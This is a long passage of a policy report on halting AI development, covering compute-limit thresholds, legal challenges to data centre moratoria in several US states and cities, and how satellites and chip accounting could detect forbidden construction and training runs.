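The true rate is uncertain. Ho's team gave a range equivalent to about 1.8 to 5.3, and in January 2025 Amodei guessed about 4. Later that year, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most past gains came from methods that help large runs far more than small ones. If they are right, a low limit such as MIRI's weakens more slowly than the table suggests.

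AI may now be speeding up the search for better methods. Reason reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. METR measured what the models could do, so its result does not directly give a value for *r*. But if methods began to improve twice as fast, a threefold yearly fall would become a ninefold one.

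Progress can also come in jumps. Ho's team estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold on its own. A regulator who lowered the limit on a fixed timetable would be unprepared for another invention like that.

If the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by a factor of three each year, a regulator would have to cut the 10^24 FLOP limit to about 10^23 after two years and 4 × 10^22 after three to keep that level out of reach. The limit on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 H100-equivalents to about five after one year and less than one after three. Enforcement would eventually reach home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and consider it morally undesirable to try. This is their main reason for also restricting research into better training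 methods.

Someone also needs the power to change numerical limits quickly. In the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body can change a limit immediately if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. If a legislature writes a limit into a statute without giving an agency the power to revise it, lowering the limit requires another statute.

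### Exemptions and work already under way

The data centre bill contains no exemptions, which makes it easy to apply. But a site for cancer research would have to stop along with one for chatbots, which gives the bill's opponents sympathetic examples.

The MIRI draft lets people keep running existing models. Its technical body could also permit training runs above 10^24 operations for purposes such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medicine, though the United States or China could veto any permit. A company might describe a general-purpose model as a medical one to get such a permit. To catch this, inspectors would see the training code and data before any run above 10^22 operations began, and could question, for example, why a model for reading X-rays was to be trained on a large part of the internet. They would also check that the developer used only training methods from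 an approved list.

Under ControlAI's proposed ban, a developer accused of intentionally working towards superintelligence could not escape conviction by showing that the work was meant to bring benefits, followed a voluntary code or was a by-product of other research. The ban would also apply to the Crown, so government and military laboratories would get no general exemption. This avoids the problem of the 1958 nuclear moratorium, when the United States secretly exempted its own small experiments, but it makes support from a defence ministry less likely.

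Drafters must also decide what happens to unfinished work. Under the data centre bill, construction may not "commence or proceed" after the law takes effect, so developers would have to stop work on half-finished buildings. Exempting unfinished projects would give companies a reason to start as many as possible before the vote. But the bill makes no exception even for work to keep rain out of an unfinished building, and developers with permits may sue.

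The British draft would take effect three months after becoming law, and each further day of forbidden work would count as a new offence. With the chips in the table above, a 20-megawatt site could complete four runs of 10^25 operations before the ban began. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to move chip clusters into declared sites. A government that discovers a training run above the limits must halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval.

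| Measure | What it forbids | Exemptions | Work under way | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre bill | Building or upgrading AI data centres | None | Stops at once | A new statute |
| MIRI draft | Training above 10^24 operations | Case by case | Stops unless approved | Evidence that AI can proceed safely |
| British draft | Superintelligence and automated AI research | None for beneficial aims or for the state | Three months' notice | No end planned |
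| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and precursors; for a time, advanced development | Less advanced AI without precursors | Covers possession of existing systems | Ban: no end planned. Pause: rules from a new department |

### When the halt ends

The 2023 open letter proposed "at least 6 months", and New York's order lasts up to a year. A fixed end date makes clear when the halt is over, but it may arrive before anyone has solved the problem, and companies can spend the time preparing to restart. In an emergency, the British draft allows a minister to order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months. The minister can renew the order only after reviewing it and giving Parliament the reasons.

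A halt can instead last until officials finish a study or write rules. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would continue until a new department was running and had set clear rules and review processes, so officials would control its length. A president who wanted faster AI development could appoint a secretary to write lenient rules within weeks, while one who wanted a permanent ban could leave the department unstaffed. Congress could guard against both by writing minimum standards into the law and setting a date when the pause ends unless Congress renews it. Delay is a realistic worry, since the White House missed its September 2025 deadline for new rules on dangerous virus research and the suspension of funding continued.

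To end the halt under the data centre bill, Congress would have to pass one or more further laws. Together, these would have to require federal review and approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and ensure that AI companies' wealth was shared with the public. They would also have to let affected communities reject new data centres, and prevent those centres from raising consumers' electricity bills or worsening climate change. One of the laws would have to end the halt expressly.

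Those conditions would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the whole bill with an ordinary statute even if no one had met them. In practice, they would make the halt continue by default. Ending it would normally require both chambers and the president to agree, so opponents of AI would need only to block a vote.

The most demanding condition is proof of safety. The bill's findings quote a 2025 statement whose signatories include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The statement would keep a ban on superintelligence in place until there is strong public support and scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably". Like the organisers of the 2015 summit on gene editing, the signatories named nobody to decide whether a consensus exists.

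Scher and colleagues suggest more specific evidence, including years of success in solving problems of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They also want strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to build the technology carefully. They expect this could take decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the danger substantially, but that governments should prepare for a longer one because they can end it early.

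A long halt might also make the evidence harder to get. Amodei argued that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, and the same could be true again if researchers are allowed to study only models below a low limit. The MIRI draft's exemption for safety evaluations would help, but each large run under it would create the kind of model that the treaty is meant to prevent.

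### Whether progress would jump afterwards

Opponents of a building pause argue that it would only postpone growth in computing capacity, which would then happen faster. Chip designers would keep working during the pause, and developers would save money and plan new sites. Chips have recently been doubling their computing per watt about every two years, so a 20-megawatt site built after a two-year pause could do twice as much as one built before it. Many companies would also start building at the same time. Society might have less time to adapt than if growth had been steady.

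This objection is weaker than it appears. Companies could use better training methods at their existing sites throughout the pause, so those gains would come before it ended. The remaining gains would be spread out, because new sites take a year or more to build. Even after catching up, AI would probably be no more advanced than it would have been without a pause, and the delay might be useful.

The objection is much stronger against a pause on training that lets companies keep buying chips. Suppose that each year the stock of chips doubles and the number of operations needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds. After two years, companies would have four times the computing capacity and each operation would achieve nine times as much, so they could start training runs with 36 times the effective computing power of those before the pause. The real jump might be smaller, because researchers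 cannot be sure a method works at large scale until they try it in a large run.

A government could reduce the jump by halting chip purchases and training together, or by raising the training limit in steps, with safety tests between them. Scher and colleagues would restrict research too, so that fewer new methods were ready when the halt ended. But their draft leaves existing chips in place so that people can keep using today's AI. They concede that this might let a country that broke the agreement act quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

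### Pausing and overseeing

The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, argues that moratoria do not replace oversight. Under the data centre bill, for example, companies could still train and release any model they liked on their existing chips during the halt. The bill would require quarterly reports to Congress on eleven subjects, including water use, noise and wages, but not on what the chips are computing.

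Supporters can reply that a halt would give companies a reason to accept oversight, because AI developers that want new data centres would have to back a safety law they might otherwise lobby against. This incentive works only if the halt hurts the companies that have influence in Congress. A firm that already owns large data centres might be content to see its smaller rivals unable to build any. Another argument for a halt is that stopping construction is quicker than writing good rules for a technology that changes every few months.

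The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closer to meeting the objection, because it would create a department to monitor the most advanced systems and review them before release. But the department could not start monitoring until it had staff, and companies would keep running their existing models in the meantime. Congress could shorten the gap by giving an existing agency temporary power to inspect those models from the day the pause began.

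## Finding the legal power and defending it in court

An American state can regulate almost anything to protect public health and safety unless a constitution or a federal law prevents it. Cities and counties have only the powers their state has given them. Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, but its power over interstate commerce is broad enough to cover AI. Which of these governments can order a pause depends on the activity to be paused.

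### Powers a government can use

| Power | What it can stop | Who enforces it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local zoning | New buildings and new uses of land | City or county officials | Ends at the city or county line |
| State environmental permits | Projects that need permission to pollute the air, draw water or fill wetlands | State environmental agency | Projects that need no such permit |
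| Grid connection | Large new demands for electricity | Utilities and grid operators, under state and federal regulators | Sites that generate their own power |
| Governor's order | Whatever state agencies already have discretion to refuse | Those agencies | Cannot change a statute |
| Federal statute | Construction, chip sales or training anywhere in the country | A federal department | Congress has to pass it |

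Zoning, permits and grid rules apply to buildings and the services they need, not to training at existing sites. To halt training without a new law from Congress, a president would need an existing statute that allowed it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of great economic and political importance, and no current statute plainly covers AI training. Even under a new statute, the federal government would need its own inspectors or would have to pay states to help, because the Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot order state officials to enforce federal law.

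Local governments have acted most often. *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US* (Giella, 2026) reports that voters took the restrictive side in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026. They rejected 13 measures that would have helped developers and approved 27 that either restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them without legally binding anyone.

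Refusing a grid connection can stop a large project unless the developer generates power on site. Gas turbines usually need an air permit, so a state that controls both grid connections and air permits can block that option too. But the federal government shares control of the grid. The law firm Phillips Lytle (2026) notes that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission issued its own order to New York's grid operator in June, a month before Hochul acted.

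*Nashville Authorizes Eminent Domain for DC BLOX Site Near Zoo* (Bavto, 2026) reports that Nashville's council voted 27 to 5 on 4 August to let the city buy a data centre site beside the Nashville Zoo or take it by eminent domain, the power to acquire private land for public use at a fair price. This costs more than a pause, but paying the owner avoids most of the claims that developers bring against one. A court could still ask whether the purchase serves a real public purpose.

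### New York's order and the stricter bill

Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. It requires the state's Department of Environmental Conservation to hold back discretionary permits for building or expanding a data centre that meets the 50-megawatt threshold, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). A permit is discretionary if officials have to use judgement in granting it. Large data centres often need one for their diesel backup generators or for the water they draw.

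The order exempts sites used primarily for manufacturing, research, education or medical care, and Empire AI, the state's research consortium. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) describes the exemption as covering only specified research, so an AI company might not qualify by calling its training site a research facility.

Applications that the department had declared complete before 14 July go ahead under the old rules. This may have spared the state some lawsuits, because New York law sets deadlines for deciding an application once it is complete. The order also does not affect local permits, so a project of any size can proceed with a town's approval if it needs no discretionary permit from the department.

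Hochul's press release announced a pause of up to a year, but Phillips Lytle notes that the order contains no such deadline. The pause lasts until another agency, the Department of Public Service, finishes a statewide environmental review, unless a governor revokes the order first.

The legislature had already passed a stricter measure, the Responsible Data Center Development Act, on 4 June. Hochul has not signed it. Foley & Lardner report that one of her staff called the bill complicated and said an order was the fastest way to act while talks with lawmakers continued. Dalban reported that the bill had still not reached her in early December. New York's legislature can wait months before delivering a bill it has passed, and the governor's time to sign or veto starts only on delivery.

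Maine nearly became the first state to pause new data centres. Its legislature passed a bill in April that would have stopped both state and local agencies from accepting applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it over one project, a $550 million data centre at a closed paper mill in Jay. The developers had a contract and several permits, and promised at least 100 permanent jobs. In *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, published by the Maine Governor's Office, Mills said she supported a temporary moratorium and would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay. The legislature sustained the veto the following week. Mills did sign a law that excludes data centres from the state's business tax incentives.

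| | New York order | New York bill | Maine bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| What stops | Discretionary permits from one state department | State permits | State and local applications |
| Projects spared | Application complete before 14 July | Construction already begun | No exemption for Jay |
| Length | Until a review is finished | One year | Until 1 November 2027 |
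| Status, early December 2026 | In force | Passed, unsigned | Vetoed |

The New York order and bill treat some unfinished projects in opposite ways. A developer with a complete application who has not broken ground can continue under the order but would have to stop under the bill. A developer who has started building but still needs a state permit cannot proceed under the order but would be allowed to finish under the bill.

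### Pauses without clear authority

If a court finds that a government had no power to order a pause, it can strike the pause down for everyone. Hill County was the first county in Texas to adopt a pause, and a developer called RCM Hill sued it for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties, unlike cities, generally have no zoning power. The county backed down before any court ruled. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* reports that the commissioners repealed the pause two weeks after adopting it and replaced it with a checklist for developers. RCM Hill dropped the suit in return for $100,000 in legal fees.

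The Logan County board in Illinois approved a 12-month pause in May, but the state's attorney, the elected prosecutor who also advises the board, declared it invalid. In July, Olsen (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium declared invalid* that the board could vote on a $5 billion data centre as soon as August.

Emergency powers are quick to use but need strong evidence. California lets a county freeze development without the usual notice and hearings if it finds a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. Imperial County used this power against what would be the state's largest data centre. The developer argues that local opposition is not such a threat, and at a hearing on 28 July the court pressed the county to say what irreparable harm it feared.

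A county that cannot impose a pause may still be able to review each project slowly. Developers in Hood County, Texas, sued, claiming that their plan for two data centres had been approved automatically. A judge dismissed the suit in July, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026).

### Projects already under way

A developer who has begun a project may have a vested right to finish it under the old rules. If a court agrees, that project goes ahead and the pause stays in force for everyone else. States differ on when the right begins. In some, filing an application is enough, but in many others the developer must have a permit and have spent substantial money in reliance on it.

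Bethlehem, Pennsylvania, adopted new data centre rules in October. On 12 November its planning commission voted 5 to 0 to approve a project whose developers had applied earlier, because the chairman said the commission had to judge it by the old ordinance.

Trenton, Ohio, is a harder case. In November about 80 per cent of its voters approved a charter amendment that bans data centres above 25 megawatts. The property company Prologis was already building a 250-megawatt centre there. The city had issued a zoning certificate in December 2025, and Prologis had since spent more than $42 million. Prologis sued in federal court on 12 November, claiming a vested right under Ohio law. The city has said it will defend the suit, while lawyers for residents want the city to revoke the certificate. Giella's account suggests that Prologis has a strong claim, because the city approved the project and the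 company has already spent heavily on it.

ECO TIP West makes a similar claim against Chatham County, North Carolina. It spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt site after the county issued a permit confirming that the zoning allowed it.

The dispute in Nashville shows how much can depend on exactly when a right vests. The Atlanta developer DC BLOX bought the site beside the zoo for $23 million in July 2026 and applied for permits that month. The city's zoning code had no category for data centres, so the zoning administrator classed the building as a warehouse, which was permitted on the site. On 21 July the council unanimously paused all data centre permits until 1 December, according to the Nashville Scene. It also passed permanent rules that forbid a data centre on the site.

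The administrator liked the new rules but thought state law required him to apply the old ones, because DC BLOX had filed first. The zoo and a council member, Courtney Johnston, appealed. Johnston said that by his reasoning developers "could draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and claim a vested right (The Nashville Focal, *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge*, 2026). The zoo argued that the right requires an issued building permit. DC BLOX replied that its vested right was to the use of the land and didn't require a building permit.

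Montesinos (2026) reports in *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center* that the zoning board sided with the zoo on 3 December, so DC BLOX cannot proceed under the old rules. The company can appeal, and the board's chairman called the state law "weirdly written". The Tennessee Court of Appeals found in *Steven Snyder, et al. v. Second Avenue Nashville Property, LLC, et al* that a trial judge had earlier misread the same law in a case about tall buildings.

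If the right begins on filing, developers can rush in applications while a council debates new rules, but if it begins only when a permit is issued, officials can delay an application until those rules take effect.

Vested rights would be a weaker defence against a national pause, because a federal statute overrides state law. If the federal data centre bill left buildings half-finished, their owners would have to rely on the Constitution instead.

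### Due process and equal treatment

The Constitution forbids the government from taking away property without due process of law. Due process usually means notice and a fair hearing, and it also rules out purely arbitrary decisions. A company must first show that it had a property right, and DC BLOX's federal lawsuit against Nashville failed because the company did not show one.

DC BLOX sued on 11 August, calling the pause a "targeted attack". It claimed that the city had violated due process and equal protection (the rule against treating similar people differently without good reason). As evidence, it pointed out that the city had kept reviewing another data centre whose application was pending when the pause began, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026). It asked the court to nullify the pause and award damages.

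In October the judge dismissed DC BLOX's suit, ruling in part that the company was inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The judge did not rule that the pause was lawful. *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied* (Byrom, 2026) reports that the judge also refused an injunction, which would have blocked the pause during the case, but gave the company 21 days to file a clearer complaint. DC BLOX was due back in federal court on 1 December, the day the pause expired.

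A city that drafts a pause with one project in mind could still be vulnerable to the claim of unequal treatment. Courts normally accept any rational reason for treating two developers differently, so Nashville would need only a plausible one. Applying the same cut-off date to both developers would be safer.

### Compensation for a pause

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A rule can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a rule that permanently removes all economic value from land nearly always requires payment.

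Landowners around Lake Tahoe tried to extend this to temporary bans. A regional agency had stopped most building near the lake for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the water. The owners argued that the agency had to pay them because they had lost all use of their land during that time. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Court rejected this argument 6–3. It held that judges must consider the property's whole life, including the years after the pause. They should weigh how much value the owner lost, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

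Some arithmetic makes the majority's view easier to accept. If a project's value arrives *T* years late and investors discount the future at a yearly rate *r*, the share of value lost is:

1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*

At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a one-year pause costs the owner 9 per cent of the asset's present value and a 32-month pause costs 22 per cent, both far short of a total loss. The formula leaves out interest on loans, cancelled contracts and a lost place in the queue for a grid connection, any of which could make the loss larger.

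The Court did not approve every temporary pause. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a pause of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". The owner's expectations also matter. Prologis invested after the city had approved its project, whereas DC BLOX bought its site while city leaders were looking for ways to stop the project.

A government can't avoid these claims by delaying a decision indefinitely. In a separate Nashville dispute, the developer SW Nashville waited four years because the city had put an indefinite hold on its permit application. A trial judge dismissed its suit as premature, but a federal appeals court revived it on 14 August, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). SW Nashville says the delay cost it millions of dollars, according to Inverse Condemnation's *CA6 Takings Claim Ripe When Govt Kiboshed Permit Application*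 (2026). The appeals court did not decide whether the city owes anything. Its ruling binds federal trial courts in Tennessee, Ohio, Kentucky and Michigan. It doesn't bind courts in New York, but a developer there could use the same reasoning against an order with no end date.

An owner who wins a takings case normally gets money, and the pause continues. A national halt on construction could therefore survive in court and still be expensive for the government. A halt on training might cost less, because the Court in *Lucas* said that owners of movable property, such as equipment, should know that new rules might make it worthless. AI chips are movable property, though their owners would probably argue that nobody foresaw a ban on the chips' main use.

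### Federal law that overrides a state pause

A valid federal law defeats a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also reserve a whole subject for the federal government. In that case, whether a state's pause survives in court can depend on the reason the state gives for it. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Congress had reserved nuclear safety for federal regulators, so utilities sued. The Supreme Court upheld the pause in 1983 because it accepted that California's reason was economic, namely that the plants might become too costly to run without a place for their waste.

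New York's order gives a similar kind of reason, that ordinary customers should not pay for the grid upgrades data centres need. If Congress reserved AI safety for a federal department, a pause justified by electricity bills might survive even if one justified by the danger of superintelligence did not. But relying on electricity bills also limits what a state can do, because they give it no grounds to restrict training at a site that already has its power.

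WilmerHale expects developers to use other federal arguments. They could claim that a state has intruded on federal control of wholesale electricity, discriminated against business from other states or interfered with existing contracts. They could also argue free speech, though this matters more for a ban on research than for a ban on buildings.

### The drilling pause of 2010

The federal government has paused an industry before, and it lost the first court ruling on the pause. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and started a huge oil spill. On 28 May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, halted deepwater drilling for six months, including work at 33 wells. A statute let him suspend drilling to prevent serious harm, so the dispute was mainly about his reasons for doing so.

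Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied ships to the rigs, sued with other companies. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman blocked the pause as arbitrary. He found that the government had not explained why a failure on one rig meant all the others were dangerous, or why it had drawn the line at 500 feet of water. The government's report had also implied that outside engineers supported the pause, which several of them had publicly denied.

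An appeals court refused to suspend Feldman's ruling, partly because it saw no sign that companies would resume drilling before the appeal. On 12 July Salazar withdrew the order and issued a new one that stopped nearly all the same rigs. The new order defined the forbidden work by equipment type instead of water depth, set out more evidence and set an end date of 30 November. Feldman later held the government in contempt for evading his ruling, but the appeals court reversed that finding in 2012 because his ruling had blocked only the first order.

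Salazar lifted the second pause in October, seven weeks early, but until the end of February 2011 his department approved no wells of the kind it had stopped. Slow permitting had extended the halt by more than four months with no order in force, and Feldman told the department to decide several delayed applications within 30 days.

The government's initial loss in court had little practical effect because the rigs stayed idle. An AI company might use such a gap to train a model. Twenty days passed between Feldman's ruling and the second order, which is how long a 20-megawatt site of H100s needs for a training run of 10^25 operations.

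### Drafting a pause that can survive

These cases suggest a checklist for anyone drafting a pause:

- Name the statute that gives the power, and have the government's own lawyers confirm in writing that it covers a pause. An emergency power needs evidence of an emergency.
- Set out the harm, the evidence for it and the reason for the exact threshold. If the order cites experts, they should see the final wording. New York would have to explain why 50 megawatts is the right line when its legislature chose 20.
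- Give an end date, preferably within a year, and require a fresh decision with new evidence to extend it. If a study runs late, officials should have to justify more time publicly.
- Choose one test for projects already under way, such as an issued permit and finished foundations, and apply it to every developer. Owners also need permission to make a half-built site safe and a way to apply for relief from unusual hardship.
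- For a pause on training, plan for an early defeat in court. Congress could send all challenges to one court and limit its power to suspend the pause before a final ruling. It did both for price controls in the Second World War, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in *Yakus v. United States* (1944).

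## Detecting forbidden construction and computing

Even a pause that courts uphold will fail if developers can break it unnoticed. Officials can detect forbidden construction by looking for building sites, which are large and take a long time to finish. Forbidden training is much harder to detect because officials have to know what the chips inside a finished building are doing.

### From bare land to a working site

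The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so an inspector has many months to notice one under construction. The first traces are records of the land purchase and applications for zoning approval, grid power and an air permit. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that an air permit file gives the number and power of the backup generators, and often the owner's name and blueprints. Developers usually buy enough generators to cover the site's peak demand, but at the largest sites they increasingly buy far fewer, so an estimate of peak demand based on the permit alone can be too low.

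Satellite images then show whether the plans are going ahead. Free images are too coarse to show equipment, but they are taken frequently and reveal cleared ground and new roofs. Epoch AI's researchers knew only which county in Mississippi an Amazon campus was in, and found it by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. Sharper images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. They show the cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and substation (where transformers lower the voltage of the incoming power) that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

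Images can also catch false statements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100-megawatt site in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 its builder, Khazna, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days before the announcement shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Under a building pause, the same comparison would show whether a developer who claimed to have stopped work had.

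Musk's company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, but photographs taken from a chartered aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and by October a satellite image showed 12. Because the turbines stood in the open, anybody could compare their number with the permit. FAS considers images much better for tracking construction than for tracking what a finished site does.

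Chip deliveries are hard to see from outside, so an inspector would need invoices, shipping records and serial numbers. Once the site is running, electricity bills show how heavily the equipment is used, but they may look much the same whether it spent the month training a model or answering customers' questions.

### Measuring Horinger from outside

Outsiders can estimate the computing capacity of a data centre they cannot enter, such as Huawei's at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) based their estimate on the site's cooling, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that the building must remove. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated from each unit's type and size how much heat it could remove, and converted the total into power for computing equipment.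 They left out one group of buildings that had too few cooling towers for AI chips. The four remaining buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then looks for signs of which buildings were running. One image showed water vapour over a cooling tower, and another showed coloured fringes on the fans, which appear when the blades are turning because a satellite records each colour at a different moment. Three of the four buildings showed such signs. The paper estimates their power at 170 megawatts, after allowing for reports that only about 76 per cent of the racks in the area are occupied.

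Satellites cannot show which chips are inside a data centre, so Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips enter service four months after Huawei sells them. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older chips, for a total of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000.

The top of that range is nearly four times the bottom, but whether this matters depends on the rule. At the speeds assumed earlier for an H100, the site could perform 10^25 operations in two days at the top and eight at the bottom. Either way, it could easily break the limit in the Sanders and Casar bill. Reaching a limit of 10^27 operations would take anywhere from about seven months to more than two years, so a regulator would want better figures.

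Horinger was also publicly known. Officials held a ceremony when land clearing began in October 2023, and the local government announced that one of the buildings had passed its completion checks. Cottier and Bye therefore measured a known site, which is easier than finding a hidden one.

Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a Google building in Omaha, the cooling method gave almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. But when the researchers mistook one kind of cooler for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

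### Why small sites are harder to find

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a limit on computing into three tasks: stopping known sites from breaking the rule, bringing newly made chips into monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most of the effort had gone into monitoring known sites. Seven of the eight, for example, call for on-site inspectors. The researchers expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit is lowered.

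Researchers using public sources have located a substantial share of the world's AI computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten credit Epoch AI with finding the sites that house 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips. By July 2026 its list covered about 27 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). Epoch AI put the share at 46 per cent on 3 December, with a 90 per cent range from 30 to 79. These figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that a government with legal powers could find most large sites. Epoch AI warns that its list omits many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing capacity.

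Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre that size usually has cooling towers, which are rare on other buildings that small. Smaller data centres can use the same kind of cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels. The threshold is based on a single study, in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents would escape notice.

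Utilities can help find data centres by looking for customers whose demand barely changes between day and night, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also use power steadily. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres use more than 100 kilowatts.

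A site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^27 operations but only 29 days to perform 10^25. Satellites could therefore be a major means of enforcing a high limit, but not the limits that Sanders and Casar or MIRI propose. The amount of computing that can escape detection also grows over time, because each new generation of chips does more computing with the same power.

### Counting the chips

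*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes concentrating on tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. One reason is that developers are getting better at spreading a training run over several sites, so a regulator who looks only for big buildings could miss it. Another is that few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point to TSMC and ASML, and also to SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only producers of the fast memory that AI chips need.

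The method resembles a stock count in a warehouse:

missing chips = chips made − chips found in monitored sites − chips confirmed destroyed

Production records show how many chips were made. A regulator could check a chip designer's figures against those of the factory and the memory supplier, since a false total would escape notice only if it matched in all three sets of books. Sales registers then show who bought each batch. Owners declare what they hold and where, and inspectors visit to count the chips, compare serial numbers and install cameras to check that none leave.

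Public counts fall well short of this standard. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates chip sales from revenue and prices because Nvidia does not consistently report sales of each type of chip. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* covers only the five largest designers and has no figures for some of them before 2024. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

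Estimates of lawful chip sales can be uncertain enough to matter. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers have legally bought more than 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign suppliers, with a 90 per cent range from 395,000 to 570,000. That range spans 175,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^26 operations in under 17 days. Actual sales records would remove most of that uncertainty, but they would not include smuggled chips.

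Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. Using several servers in different places would narrow down its location. Each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

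### How many missing chips would matter

If an inspectorate could account for 99 per cent of the world's AI chips, its success would still depend on how many chips made up the other 1 per cent.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold by January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that each quarter's sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total has grown at the same rate, it was about 35 million by December 2026. Liang's figures imply about 44 million, but they seem to include sites still under construction. News reports of 20 million AI chips, such as the one quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly* in summer 2026, count individual chips, and a recent Nvidia chip has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s.

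One per cent of 35 million is 350,000. If somebody gathered those chips together, and each achieved 40 per cent of 10^15 operations per second, they would perform:

350,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 1.4 × 10^20 operations per second

At that rate they would reach 10^26 operations in about eight days. Training in a less precise number format, as most leading developers now do, would halve the time. In January, when 1 per cent was 150,000 chips, the same run would have taken 19 days. The danger would therefore have more than doubled since then, even with no change in the inspectors' success rate.

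The absolute number of missing chips is therefore what matters. The table shows how many H100s could reach each limit by running continuously for a year, and what share of 35 million they represent.

| Limit on operations | H100s needed to reach it in a year | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 80 | 1 in 440,000 |
| 10^25 | 800 | 1 in 44,000 |
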